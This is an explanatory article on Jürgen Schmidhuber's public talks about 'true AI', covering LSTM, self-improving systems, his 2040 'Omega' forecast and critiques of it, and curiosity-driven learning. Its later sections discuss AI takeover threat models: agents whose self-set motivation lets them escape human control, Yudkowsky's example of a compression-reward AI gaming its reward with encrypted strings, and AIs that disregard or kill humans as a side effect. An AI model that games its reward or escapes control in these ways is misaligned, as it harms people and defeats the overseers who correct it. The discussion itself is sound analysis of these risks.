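# Jürgen Schmidhuber's talks on how true artificial intelligence will change everything

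## Schmidhuber and the TEDxLakeComo talk of 2017

Jürgen Schmidhuber, born in Munich in 1963, is a German computer scientist who works on artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units. He has directed the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence Research (IDSIA), near Lugano, Switzerland, since 1995, and has also headed an AI program at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia since 2021. Since the early 2010s he has given much the same public talk at TEDx events, scientific conferences and company meetings, often under the title "True Artificial Intelligence Will Change Everything". In it he predicts that machines will learn to improve themselves, overtake humans and spread through the galaxy, while humans play a minor part.

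In *Falling Walls*, a 2017 Scientific American essay that puts the talk's argument in writing, Schmidhuber uses "true AI" to mean a machine that learns without a teacher to solve all kinds of problems in unfamiliar surroundings. The speech recognizers and translation programs of the time fell well short of that because engineers trained each of them for one job. The talk draws on Schmidhuber's own work on a neural network that large companies had adopted by 2017 and on his older plan for programs that rewrite how they learn.

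### LSTM and the 1987 thesis

Long short-term memory, or LSTM, is a recurrent neural network with an internal memory. Recurrent networks read a sequence, such as words or slices of sound, one step at a time and combine each new input with their own previous state. Early recurrent networks forgot quickly because of how they were trained. Training compares the network's output with the right answer and sends a correction back through the earlier steps, and each step multiplies that correction by some factor. With a factor of 0.9, about 0.00003 of the correction is left after 100 steps, so the network never learns that an early word matters to a late one. Sepp Hochreiter, a student of Schmidhuber's, analyzed this problem in 1991, and the two published LSTM as a remedy in 1997.

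The remedy is a memory cell with gates. The version that became standard in 2000 updates its memory as follows: new memory = (forget gate × old memory) + (input gate × new candidate value). Each gate is a number between 0 and 1, which the network learns to set based on its input. When the forget gate is at 1 and the input gate is at 0, the cell keeps its contents unchanged, and the correction travels back through it at full strength. In 2006 the lab published connectionist temporal classification, a training method that lets a network turn sound into letters without anyone marking where each letter begins. Google combined it with LSTM to improve speech recognition on Android phones, according to Synced's *Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2017). LSTM dominated much of language processing in the 2010s, but the transformer has since replaced it in the leading language models.

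The other part is self-improving AI, a system that learns to improve its own learning algorithm, and then the way it makes those improvements. Schmidhuber proposed it in his 1987 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*. He argued there that no small set of algorithms captures learning, so a system should also learn its methods of learning. Every problem then becomes at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies for solving it. Improving a strategy is also a problem, so it splits in the same way, and so on.

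One design applied genetic programming to itself. Genetic programming varies programs at random, keeps the ones that do best on a task and varies those. In Schmidhuber's design, the procedure that makes the variations also evolves, and so does the procedure that varies that procedure. In his slides *Learning how to Learn Learning Algorithms*, Schmidhuber (2017) calls the thesis the first concrete design of a recursively self-improving AI and contrasts it with I. J. Good's informal 1965 remarks about an "intelligence explosion". In *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, Schmidhuber (2020) recalls that he drew a robot bootstrapping itself on the thesis cover.

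At 24 he was more modest about his achievement. He conceded in the abstract that his few experiments did not show concrete cases of self-reference, that the available computers were clearly too weak, and that the work was more an inspiration than a practical guide. The 1987 date he gives in nearly every version of the talk therefore refers to a design and some small trials.

Later systems did modify themselves, on small problems. In a 1997 experiment, two simulated agents had to navigate a world with two doors and two keys, and each could rewrite its own rules of behavior as it went. The system saved a checkpoint before each round of changes. It then compared the reward per time step since each checkpoint with the rate since the previous one, and undid any changes that had not been followed by a lasting rise. Through self-modification alone, the agents cut their steps per trial from 300,000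 to 5,000. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003 is a theoretical design with a stricter test. Its program may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving mathematically that the rewrite serves a goal its user has set.

### Sixteen minutes in Cernobbio

Schmidhuber presented this material at TEDxLakeComo on 11 November 2017. He spoke at Villa Erba in Cernobbio, according to *Professor Schmidhuber at TEDxLakeComo* (2017), a notice from his university, USI. About 900 people attended, according to *TEDx LakeComo 2017, tutti i video* (2017), and the day's theme was "What if…?" TEDx posted the recording, *True Artificial Intelligence will change everything* (2017), on YouTube ten days later, and it has drawn about 594,000 views.

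Schmidhuber opens *True Artificial Intelligence will change everything* by recalling that as a boy he wanted to maximize his impact on the world. He says he was smart enough to see that he was not very smart, so he planned to build a machine that would learn to become much smarter than himself, let it solve the problems he could not, and retire. His 1987 thesis was the first attempt at such a machine. Thirty years later, he tells the audience that he is "still pretty much saying the same thing", except that more people are listening.

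He says they are listening because methods from his lab now run on three billion smartphones. The essay breaks this figure down into over two billion Android phones and almost a billion iPhones. Apple, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon rely heavily on those methods, above all on LSTM. He compares the network to a brain of 100 billion neurons, each with about 10,000 connections, which start out random and change with experience. He says that computers have become ten times cheaper every five years since 1941, and that within a few decades a small device will compute as much as a human brain. In 2011 his team's networks achieved what he calls the first superhuman result in computer vision, and soon afterwards they won contests in medical imaging. He predicts that all medical diagnosis will soon be superhuman and that the law will require it.

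So far every system in the talk has learned from human examples. About eleven minutes in, Schmidhuber introduces machines that set their own goals and invent their own experiments, as babies do. He calls this artificial curiosity. The English captions have him adding that a recent buzzword for it is "power plane", which is a mishearing of PowerPlay, his 2011 method for training a problem solver by always searching for the simplest problem it cannot yet solve. (The same captions have LSTM "permitting" the modern world where he evidently said "permeating".)

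From this, Schmidhuber predicted that an AI on the level of a crow or a small monkey, which did not yet exist, would arrive in not so many years. He said human-level AI might need only a few decades more, because evolution took 3.5 billion years to produce a monkey but only some tens of millions more to get from monkeys to people, and technology moves about a million times faster. Nnaisense, a company he co-founded in 2014, was trying to build the first general-purpose AI of this kind. (By 2026 he described it as focused on asset management.) He expected the smartest AIs to choose their own goals, notice that most resources lie outside the biosphere, and emigrate. Trillions of self-replicating robot factories would carry them across the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years.

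Schmidhuber closes by saying that nothing this important has happened since life began, and that humans will not remain the crown of creation. As consolation, he says there is still beauty in being part of a grander process that leads the cosmos toward higher complexity, and that it is a privilege to witness its start.

### How the talk works on a room

The forecast of animal-level AI comes only at 11:47, and the journey into space takes about two minutes. Schmidhuber spends much longer, nearly six minutes, naming products that people in the hall own or use: the Android phone that can find the shortest way to Milan, the translate button on Facebook (four billion uses a day, 50,000 sentences a second), the voice of the Amazon Echo, and the typing suggestions on the iPhone. He adds that LSTM accounts for almost 30 percent of the computing power that Google's data centers use to run trained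 networks. When the diagram of the LSTM cell appears, he has no time to explain it and instead lists the students who made it possible.

Before Schmidhuber describes the robot factories, he tells the audience many concrete facts about the devices in their pockets, which earns him a good deal of trust. That trust is less justified for his forecast than it might seem to the audience. He states in his Scientific American essay that LSTM alone is a supervised method and is not sufficient for true AI. In the talk, he moves from the products to the curious machines in one sentence, about systems that do more than "slavishly imitate" people.

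Schmidhuber asks the audience who has heard of LSTM, then who has never heard of it, and concludes that there must be a third group who did not understand the question. The captions mark the first of two laughs here. The second comes at 7:48, after a story about a conference in the early 1990s where his audience was one young woman. He told her that he was embarrassed but would give the talk just to her, and she replied, "OK, but please hurry: I am the next speaker!" After that the captions mark nothing until the applause at the end.

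Schmidhuber had told a different version of that story in Lausanne in 2012. There it happened "the other day", and the woman wanted him to hurry because "I gotta clean up here". In that talk, *When creative machines overtake man*, Schmidhuber (2012) used the story to illustrate his theory that a joke pleases because the punch line suddenly reveals a pattern the listener can learn. At Lake Como he left out the theory and used the story to show how few people cared about neural networks when he started, which makes the three billion phones more impressive. The story is best taken as a stage joke, even if a real event lies behind it.

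### The same script elsewhere

TEDxLakeComo was one stop among many. These talks between 2012 and 2017 share its argument, its title or both:

- At TEDxLausanne, on 20 January 2012, he gave a version of 12 minutes and 47 seconds, by the listing in Schmidhuber's *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*. It already has the boyhood plan, the contest victories, the robots in space and the advice to be content with a small role, along with a claim that history is speeding up toward a date around 2040.
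- In London, probably in September 2016, a meetup group hosted "True Artificial Intelligence will Change Everything" at very short notice. The abstract in Meetup's *Juergen Schmidhuber* promises an outline of how AI "will transform every aspect of our civilisation".
- At WIRED2016, later that year, he spoke about AI spreading through the galaxy.
- In Beijing, on 28 May 2017, he opened the second day of the Global Machine Intelligence Summit under the same title, in a white outfit with a smartphone camera peeking out of the breast pocket, as Synced reported.
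- In June 2017 he gave a keynote at the AI for Good Global Summit, a meeting about using AI against problems such as hunger and poverty. The closing lines in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) match those at Lake Como almost phrase for phrase.
- In Nanjing, apparently on 11 September 2017, he gave a university seminar. The abstract, in LAMDA's *True artificial Intelligence will Change Everything*, is nearly that of the London meetup, except that AIs will now also "colonise the universe".
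- At Falling Walls in Berlin, on 9 November 2017, two days before Lake Como, he gave the talk that goes with the Scientific American essay.

Another of Schmidhuber's talks with this title opens with the Haber-Bosch process, which takes nitrogen from the air to make artificial fertilizer and so made possible most of the population growth of the 20th century. Few people in an audience would name it as the invention that did most to shape that century, though many of them would not be alive without it. Once they accept that such a little-noticed advance can matter that much, Schmidhuber can present true AI as this century's equivalent, with even greater effects. He had briefly used the same material in Lausanne, when he ranked the population explosion above cars, electricity and modern medicine.

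Schmidhuber was still using the title on 24 June 2019, when he spoke at a research institute near Vienna, according to IST Austria's *True Artificial Intelligence will Change Everything* (2019). His talks still attracted interest in March 2026, when the organizers of a lecture in Frankfurt had to move it to a larger hall, which he filled, according to the host institute, FIAS (2026).

### The "father of AI"

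Organizers usually introduce Schmidhuber with a title. TEDx wrote in its description of the Lake Como video that he "has been called the father of modern Artificial Intelligence". Falling Walls used nearly the same words for his Berlin talk, as did the hosts in Nanjing. Deutsche Telekom titled its interview *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*. None of these organizers named a person who called him that.

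The best-known source for the idea is the headline of a New York Times profile by the paper's technology reporter John Markoff, *When A.I. Matures, It May Call Jürgen Schmidhuber 'Dad'*, published on 27 November 2016. The headline is a joke about the future, qualified by "may", and Markoff also reported that Schmidhuber's vision of conscious machines arriving soon made some of his peers roll their eyes. MCML's *Thoughts on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the announcement of a lecture in Munich, put the headline at the top of his speaker biography.

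Other researchers have disputed the credit and the title. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, told The New York Times that Schmidhuber "keeps claiming credit he doesn't deserve". Schmidhuber replied that LeCun had given no examples. When The Guardian later put "father of AI" in a headline about Schmidhuber, one machine-learning researcher complained that the newspaper was handing out meaningless titles, after calling Geoffrey Hinton one of three "godfathers of AI". The complaint is fair, because Schmidhuber shares credit for LSTM, a major invention, with Hochreiter and several later students, and neural networks with many layers go back at least to the 1965 work in Ukraine of Valentin Lapa and Alexey Ivakhnenko, whom Schmidhuber himself has called the father of deep learning.

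## TEDxLausanne, 2012: the claim that history is speeding up towards 2040

At TEDxLausanne on 20 January 2012, Schmidhuber said that the most important events in human history follow one another at ever shorter intervals, and that the intervals shrink to zero around 2040. He left this claim out of his later talk at Lake Como. He calls the date Omega, a term from the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, partly because it sounds like "Oh my God". Other writers call it the singularity. His daughters were about twelve at the time, and he said they would spend a substantial part of their lives in a world where the smartest things are not humans.

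### Dividing by four

Schmidhuber starts 40,000 years before Omega, when, by his account, modern humans emerged from Africa. He divides that span by four to reach the start of farming, about 10,000 years before Omega. A quarter of that is 2,500 years, which takes him to the ancient Greeks and the founding of the major religions. He keeps dividing by four until he reaches 2030, ten years before Omega and still in the future when he spoke. He then jokes that many people have learned the hard way how difficult prediction is, including himself and the man who manages his investments.

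A series like this has to end on a date, because three quarters of the remaining time passes between each event and the next. The gaps are 30,000 years, 7,500, 1,875 and so on, and their sum never exceeds 40,000 years, however many there are. If the rule held past 2030, the next great event would come in the middle of 2037, another in the spring of 2039 and another about eight weeks before Omega, with infinitely many more in those eight weeks. Infinitely many great events cannot happen in eight weeks, so the rule must fail before 2040. Schmidhuber also compares the rise of AI to water lilies that cover twice as much of a pond every day, but that is a different kind of growth, because steady doubling never reaches infinity on any date.

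The year 2040 comes from a shorter series about computers, not from this list, in which Schmidhuber measures every event backwards from 2040. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006) begins the shorter series with Wilhelm Schickard's mechanical calculator of 1623. Charles Babbage's idea of a program-controlled computer followed about two centuries later, the work of Kurt Gödel, Alan Turing and Konrad Zuse a century after that, and the World Wide Web after another half century, in 1990. If the gap keeps halving, the remaining gaps add up to 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … = 50 years, which gives 2040. The estimate depends on these four dates and on the choice of the Web as the latest of them.

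That series also predicted a radical change by 2015. In *The New AI*, a forerunner from 2003, Schmidhuber called the extrapolation a "very naive and speculative guess driven by wishful thinking". He was confident that any upheaval in 2015 would involve universal learning algorithms and a search like his Gödel machine's. Deep learning did transform AI around 2015, which counts in his favor, but it did so through trained neural networks, including LSTM, and without the Gödel machine.

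Schmidhuber then extended the idea to all of human history, and in the papers he halved the interval at each step. He counted in lifetimes of 80 years, from 512 lifetimes before Omega to 256, 128 and so on. Schmidhuber (2006), in *2006*, a paper for a conference on the 50th anniversary of AI, gave nearly the same list and added forecasts for 2020 and 2030. The talk keeps every second entry:

| Years before 2040 (rounded) | Papers of 2006 | Talk of 2012 |
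|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | Modern humans begin to spread from Africa | Modern humans emerge from Africa |
| 20,000 | Bow and arrow | – |
| 10,000 | Farming, first permanent settlements | Farming, domestic animals, first villages |
| 5,000 | Writing; Sumer and Egypt | – |
| 2,500 | Greek science and democracy, major Asian religions | The same |
| 1,250 | Printing in China, spread of Islamic science | – |
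| 625 | Mongol Empire, guns, Renaissance, Western printing | Renaissance, printing, voyages of exploration |
| 320 | Enlightenment, first steam engines | – |
| 160 | Combustion engines, electricity, germ theory | The same, and the start of the population explosion |
| 80 | First commercial computers and spacecraft, structure of DNA | – |
| 40 | Personal computers and the Web | The Web, cheap computers, cell phones |
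| 20 | Many computers exceed brains in raw power (forecast) | – |
| 10 | Self-improving machines may run away (posed as a question) | No event given |

The talk omits writing this way, although both papers call it the most important invention of recorded history. It also omits the Enlightenment and the first commercial computers, and leaving out computers is odd in a talk about AI. If the series marked the turning points of history, removing half of them should not leave a list that still looks complete.

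### Doubts that stayed in the papers

In both papers, Schmidhuber tells the reader to take the list "with a grain of salt". He admits that he would very much like to witness Omega. He does not expect to live long past 2040, so he may be finding patterns that suit his wishes and overlooking others.

In *New Millennium AI* he also imagines a historian in 1525 who remembers the printing press (around 1444), the rediscovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. The gap has halved, so by the same reasoning history should converge around 1540.

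His most damaging doubt is that people and history books may give the same amount of space to longer and longer stretches of the past, so that the events of two to four lifetimes ago get about as much room as those of four to eight lifetimes ago. If so, anyone who lists the most memorable events will find the intervals halving towards the present, whatever actually happened. Schmidhuber suggests this may be why there have always been plenty of prophets who say the end is near.

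It is hard to tell this effect from a real acceleration. Memory would make the events converge on the list-maker's own time, here 2006, while Schmidhuber has them converge on 2040. The 34-year gap is a third of one percent of the time since farming began, far less than the error of roughly 10 percent that he allows. Only events from about the last 340 years can distinguish the two explanations, and only four of the past dates on his list are that recent.

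The talk's transcript contains none of these doubts, and Schmidhuber said three times that his dates matched "precisely". But in the same year he published an update of *New Millennium AI* (Schmidhuber, 2012), and he still ended its abstract by asking whether the acceleration is only a by-product of how humans allocate memory.

### How easily a list fits

A rough calculation, which is not Schmidhuber's, shows that an error of 10 percent leaves a lot of room for chance matches. For the date 640 years before Omega, 10 percent either way covers the years from 1336 to 1464. On a logarithmic scale, where every halving takes up the same length, such a window fills log₂(1.1/0.9), or about 29 percent, of the space from one date to the next. An event placed at random on this scale therefore has a 29 percent chance of falling in a window. If a historian can name five important events per interval,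 the chance that at least one falls in a window is 1 − 0.71⁵, or about 82 percent. With ten events it is 97 percent.

Schmidhuber's entry for 640 years before Omega, or 1400, names more than five events, and several of them did not happen close to that date. The Mongol Empire was at its largest in the late 13th century, and the Reformation began in 1517. The calculation assumes that memorable events are spread evenly over logarithmic time, which is the pattern his memory effect would produce.

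In 2014 Schmidhuber extended the series back to the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago, still dividing by four at each step and ending around 2040. This moved each of its dates in human history about 30 percent further back, well outside the old margin, but he found events for the new dates too. An Iron Age population explosion 3,300 years before Omega replaced the Greeks at 2,500, and guns and rockets in China at 800 replaced the Renaissance. The ease with which he filled both sets of dates also suggests that history has enough important events to fit almost any such series.

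Korotayev (2018) thinks similar lists by other people do show something real. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* re-analyzes two lists that were compiled independently and had no source in common. One is by Theodore Modis, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil used it in his book on the singularity. The other is by the physicist Alexander Panov. Korotayev turned the gap after each event into a rate of events per year and looked for the curve that fitted best. For both lists, the rate was roughly 2 divided by the number of years left before a singularity, which fell in 2029 for Modis's list and in 2027 for Panov's. Schmidhuber's halving list follows this formula exactly, because the next event always comes after half the remaining time.

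Korotayev had serious doubts about how Modis and Panov had chosen and dated their events, but the close agreement between their results persuaded him that the acceleration is real. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Modis and Panov both made their lists in the early 2000s, and the memory effect would make both lists converge near that time, as they do. In work published in 2005, Panov calculated that the singularity fell in 2004.

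World population is better evidence because it does not depend on anyone's choice of events. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues showed that population since the year 1 had followed the same kind of curve, which would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth began to fall below the curve in the early 1970s. Korotayev interprets the singularities in the event lists similarly, as a sign that a long acceleration is about to turn into a slowdown. On this reading, the pattern is real but Schmidhuber has drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

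### Computing power

A list of past events gives no reason why anything should happen in 2040. In the talk, Schmidhuber finds one in cheap computing. He says that computers will soon be faster than human brains, because the computing power that a Swiss franc buys grows by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade. (For the dollar he offers only 100, with a joke about the weak currency.)

Schmidhuber's estimate of how fast computing gets cheaper has fallen over the years. In both papers of 2006 it was a factor of about 1,000 per decade. At Lake Como in 2017, according to the transcript on Amara, a captioning site, he said computers were getting ten times cheaper every five years, or 100 times per decade. He kept to that rate after the release of ChatGPT. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, organism.earth's transcript of a later talk, he expects another factor of a million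 in thirty years. The lower rate fits his account of the past, in which computers went from one operation per second in 1941 to a million billion for the same price 75 years later. At 1,000 per decade, the gain would have been about 30 million times larger.

The rate matters because machines have to get from the power of one human brain to that of 10 billion, which takes 33 years at a factor of 1,000 per decade and 50 years at a factor of 100. In *New Millennium AI*, Schmidhuber expected individual machines to approach the raw power of all human brains combined between 2030 and 2040, in time for Omega. In his 2017 Scientific American essay, he expected cheap networks the size of one human cortex in about 25 years, and cheap computers with the power of all human brains a few decades later, well into the second half of the century.

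Price may explain some of this delay, since Schmidhuber did not say in 2006 that the machines would be cheap. But his 2006 figures also disagreed with each other. He predicted that the supercomputers of 2031 would have the power of 10,000 brains, which is a millionth of 10 billion. When he slowed the trend, he left Omega at 2040, though he should have moved it or found another reason for the date.

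Fast computers also need the right programs. Schmidhuber says in Lausanne that his institute has already developed mathematically optimal problem solvers, so that "blueprints of universal AIs already exist". One of these is AIXI, by his colleague Marcus Hutter. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, weights each one, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, because there are infinitely many explanations. Schmidhuber acknowledges in the talk that the blueprints are not yet practical.

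Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello attacked this part of the argument in a commentary printed with Schmidhuber's 2012 update. They wrote that the main challenge in AI is to find the right programs, which faster hardware does not supply, and that he had "tendentiously picked" his breakthroughs to suit his own kind of AI. They promised to take notice when a machine could debate them sensibly in real time. Chatbots can now do that, and they depend on more computing than anyone could have afforded in 2012, so the critics gave hardware too little credit.

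### Crows, monkeys and people

By 2017 Schmidhuber had added the argument from evolution that he gave at Lake Como, that technology moves a million times faster than biology. Evolution took tens of millions of years to get from monkeys to humans, so he reasoned that human-level AI should follow monkey-level AI within a few decades.

Dividing by the same factor of a million turns the 3.5 billion years of evolution before the monkey into 3,500 years. Counting from Zuse's computer of 1941, monkey-level AI would then arrive around the year 5440, but Schmidhuber expected an AI on the level of a crow or a monkey in "not so many years". For that to happen within a century of Zuse's computer, technology would have to move about 35 million times faster than evolution, and the step from monkey to human would then take roughly a year. The "few decades" estimate applies the factor of a million only to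 the step from monkey to human.

A more careful version would drop the million and keep the proportion. Evolution took about 99 percent of its time to reach the monkey, so engineers who get that far have done most of the work. This is a reasonable guess if AI has to develop in the same order as animals did. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher who also commented on the 2012 update, saw no sign that Schmidhuber's methods had begun to follow that path. He doubted that success on benchmarks such as handwriting recognition would help to close the enormous gap between machines and squirrels, nest-building birds or toddlers. He wrote that he would be really impressed by a robot that could assemble a toy crane from Meccano parts by looking at a picture.

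### The artificial scientist in 2026

In Lausanne, Schmidhuber said that his boyhood plan was to build a machine scientist smarter than himself. He added that his group's theory of fun, in which a machine earns a reward for discovering new patterns, already made it possible to begin building artificial scientists.

In a review on the blog Weird Things, *new name, new accent, same old singularity…* (27 March 2012), the reviewer found Schmidhuber's papers on neural networks interesting and well written, but thought that none of them brought him close to a virtual scientist, and called the talk mostly a plug for his lab. The reviewer added that scientific knowledge keeps changing and published papers are not always right, so a machine cannot produce an Einstein simply by processing what is already there. As a description of Schmidhuber's lab in 2012, the review was fair, since he conceded in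 the talk that "currently, we just have little case studies".

It has aged badly as a judgment on where the field was going. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, on 20 November. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026). The communities certified it as correct on 21 November, after several independent checks. Such checking also addresses the reviewer's worry about unreliable papers, at least in mathematics.

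Progress extends beyond mathematics. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled human would need. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour, on tasks that mostly involve software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports up to 27 hours for public models, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In *2006*, Schmidhuber forecast that by 2031 fairly general problem solvers would surpass most if not all humans in many fields of commercial interest. He called the prediction trivial, and with five years to go it looks good.

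None of this makes Omega more likely to fall in 2040. METR found that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, which is very fast, but growth with a fixed doubling time is exponential. For an Omega, the doubling time would have to keep shrinking towards zero.

The machines also took a different route from the one Schmidhuber had described. He expected true AI to learn without a teacher, by experimenting on the world as an animal or a baby does, and to surpass crows and monkeys before it reached human level. The systems of 2026 learned largely from human-written text, so they could start from what people already knew. They reached research-level mathematics while robots still lacked a crow's or a monkey's skill at handling unfamiliar objects. Sloman's toy crane remains a better test of that skill than the Riemann hypothesis.

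## Falling Walls, 2017: curious machines and what they would do with humans

A machine that learns by experimenting on the world needs a way to choose between experiments, and Schmidhuber's answer is artificial curiosity. In his essay for Falling Walls, a Berlin conference that asks 20 scientists each year which walls will fall next, he presents curiosity as the route from pattern recognizers such as LSTM to true AI. It is also a large part of his reason for thinking that true AI would leave humans alone.

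### A reward for learning something

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes the design in four steps. The machine stores everything it has done and observed. A model, such as a neural network, looks for regularities in this record and uses them to shorten it, since the machine need not store what it can predict. Whenever the model improves, the machine counts the bits it has saved. A separate controller, which chooses the machine's actions, receives that number as a reward and learns to choose actions that will lead to more of it. The reward is called compression progress:

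reward = length of the record with the old model − length of the same record with the improved model

Suppose a robot has spent an afternoon dropping balls, and its record takes up 1,000 bits. It then discovers that all the balls accelerate in the same way. The rule takes 100 bits to write down and the details it fails to predict take another 600, so the record is now 700 bits long and the controller receives 300. (The rule has to count towards the total, or the model could "explain" everything by memorizing it.)

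Dropping more balls now brings little reward, because the robot has already learned the rule. If the robot watches white noise on a screen instead, the reward is 0, because the model cannot compress 1,000 bits of noise to fewer than 1,000 bits, however long it works on them. The reward is also 0 in a dark room, where the model can already compress the record to almost nothing.

Schmidhuber's first curious system, in 1990, instead rewarded the controller for the model's errors, on the assumption that the model would learn wherever it was often wrong. That assumption fails for a fair coin, because nobody can learn to predict the tosses. A machine that earns one point per bit of surprise gets 1,000 points for every 1,000 tosses without learning anything. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, call this the "Noisy TV" problem,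 after a machine that keeps watching static. In 1991 Schmidhuber switched to rewarding the controller for the model's improvement. In a 1997 version, two programs proposed experiments and bet against each other on the results, so each gained by finding something the other could not yet predict.

He believes people work this way too. When he learned to juggle three balls as an adult, he noticed an "idiotic grin" in the mirror every time he improved. In 2008 he suggested testing the idea by asking volunteers whether they enjoy a task most while their predictions are improving fastest.

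### PowerPlay

PowerPlay applies the same idea to tasks. Most programs search for a solution to a problem that a person has set. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, has the program search for a new task and a change to its own problem solver at the same time. It accepts the first pair it finds that meets three conditions:

- The old solver cannot solve the new task.
- The changed solver can.
- The changed solver can still solve every task the program has learned before.

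Then the search starts again. The program first tries pairs that are short to describe and quick to check, so it tends to pick the easiest task it can't yet do. An early task might be to copy a pattern from input to output. Once the solver can copy any pattern, copying another one no longer counts as new, though doing an old task faster or with less memory does.

Checking that the solver can still solve every earlier task often takes more time than inventing the new one. The search is also greedy, as Schmidhuber acknowledges, so a long run of easy tasks can keep the program from learning a hard one.

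By 2017 the results were modest. Small neural networks trained with PowerPlay kept generating new tasks for themselves and reused parts of old solutions to solve them. In some of Schmidhuber's earlier experiments, a curiosity reward helped a machine collect ordinary rewards faster. He wrote in Scientific American that his lab had already built "simple 'artificial scientists'" on these principles, though the name overstates what such small experiments achieved.

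### Curiosity in language models

Since then, researchers have used curiosity to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A common method rewards a model for correct answers, but the model often settles into a few repetitive ways of reasoning. In *Count Counts* (2025), a team from Fudan University, the Shanghai Innovation Institute and Tencent added a bonus for lines of reasoning unlike those the model had already tried. The bonus significantly improved results on hard reasoning problems compared with strong existing methods.

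*CDE* (2025) gives a model a bonus for answers that the model itself rated as improbable. It caps the bonus at a set fraction of the ordinary reward, because the model could otherwise earn it by writing improbable nonsense. Schmidhuber's 1990 system had much the same problem with noise. Both methods reward novelty or surprise rather than compression progress, and use that reward to get better at problems that people have chosen.

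In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov and colleagues (2025) went further and built a language-model agent that sets its own tasks. It does so because they made inventing a task one of its stages.

Deciding what is worth learning remains hard. A machine can measure compression progress only after it has learned something, and it cannot learn everything just to find out what was worthwhile. Herrmann and Schmidhuber studied whether past progress predicts future progress. They proved that, for an idealized learner, the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one, and they found the same trend in experiments with three very simple kinds of computer. They say that generating tasks that lead to continued progress is still an open problem.

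### Why curious machines might leave us alone

Schmidhuber spreads his argument about humans over the essay and several interviews. It has five steps:

1. Smart AIs will set their own goals.
2. They will be curious about life, and about the civilization that made them, until they understand both.
3. After that they will care mostly about other AIs.
4. Most of the energy and material they want is in space, so they will go there.
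5. They will therefore have little reason to harm humans.

In an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he called the result a sort of "protection through lack of interest". In *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with the consulting firm BCG, he explained the third step by saying that people are mostly interested in those who share their goals, because they can cooperate or compete with them. He said that politicians watch other politicians and frogs are interested in other frogs.

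Two newspapers each put half of Schmidhuber's view in a headline. The Guardian's, on 18 April 2017, was "They will pay as much attention to us as we do to ants", according to a repost, 2LUXURY2's *Jürgen Schmidhuber on the robot future* (2017). In December, The Hindu published an interview from Berlin as *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017). His view had not changed, though the headlines alone suggest it had. He also told The Hindu that in the long run AIs would be much more interested in others of their kind.

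### Whose goals, and how curious?

A curious machine chooses its own experiments, but a person chose what it gets rewarded for. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) makes this point about the line of work from Schmidhuber's 1991 system to PowerPlay and its successors, in which an engineered signal still defines progress. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) calls such motivation synthetic and warns that authentic motivation could let agents escape human control, since they may enjoy tasks that are useless to us. If people set the AIs' goals, our safety depends on how well they do it, while AIs that really set their own goals may not choose curiosity.

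Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far smarter than any human, would be curious. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that such AI would probably kill everyone. In an online supplement, *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, they point out that a machine can estimate how useful information would be and seek it when it is worth the effort, without enjoying discovery. They add that an AI that began with a drive to explore might replace it with this calculation, to avoid wasting time on useless puzzles.

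Schmidhuber partly agrees. He told Fridman that a general problem solver would discover on its own that curiosity is useful, and in 2008 he wanted to build curiosity in mainly to save computing time. But if a machine is curious only because curiosity is useful, it will stop studying humans once there is nothing useful left to find out.

Being interesting isn't safe either, since biologists are interested in frogs and dissect them. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, responds to the hope that a curious AI would keep us around. They argue that even an AI that valued fascinating things could find far more fascinating uses for our matter and energy, such as building other minds to study. If humans turned out to be the most fascinating thing possible, they expect the result would be horrible.

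Yudkowsky had made a related objection to Schmidhuber in person at the 2009 Singularity Summit. Schmidhuber had proposed there that an AI's best goal is to keep improving its compression of what it observes, because this would lead it to do science and make art. Yudkowsky answered that the AI could earn more reward by building a device that encrypts long, perfectly regular strings of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. An encrypted string of a million bits looks like noise, but with the key it compresses to perhaps a few hundred bits. The AI earns nearly a million bits of reward and can repeat this with a new key. This is a strong objection to making compression progress an AI's only goal, since the highest reward may come from something we would not recognize as science.

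Under the formula, once the AIs fully understand the biosphere, it gives them a reward of 0, like the dark room. So if curiosity drives them, Schmidhuber is right that they would lose interest in us, but that interest was the only reason his argument gave for them to keep us.

### Ants, frogs and sunlight

Builders destroy ants' nests all the time, though few people hate ants. Soares made the general point on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025 that if AIs do not care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

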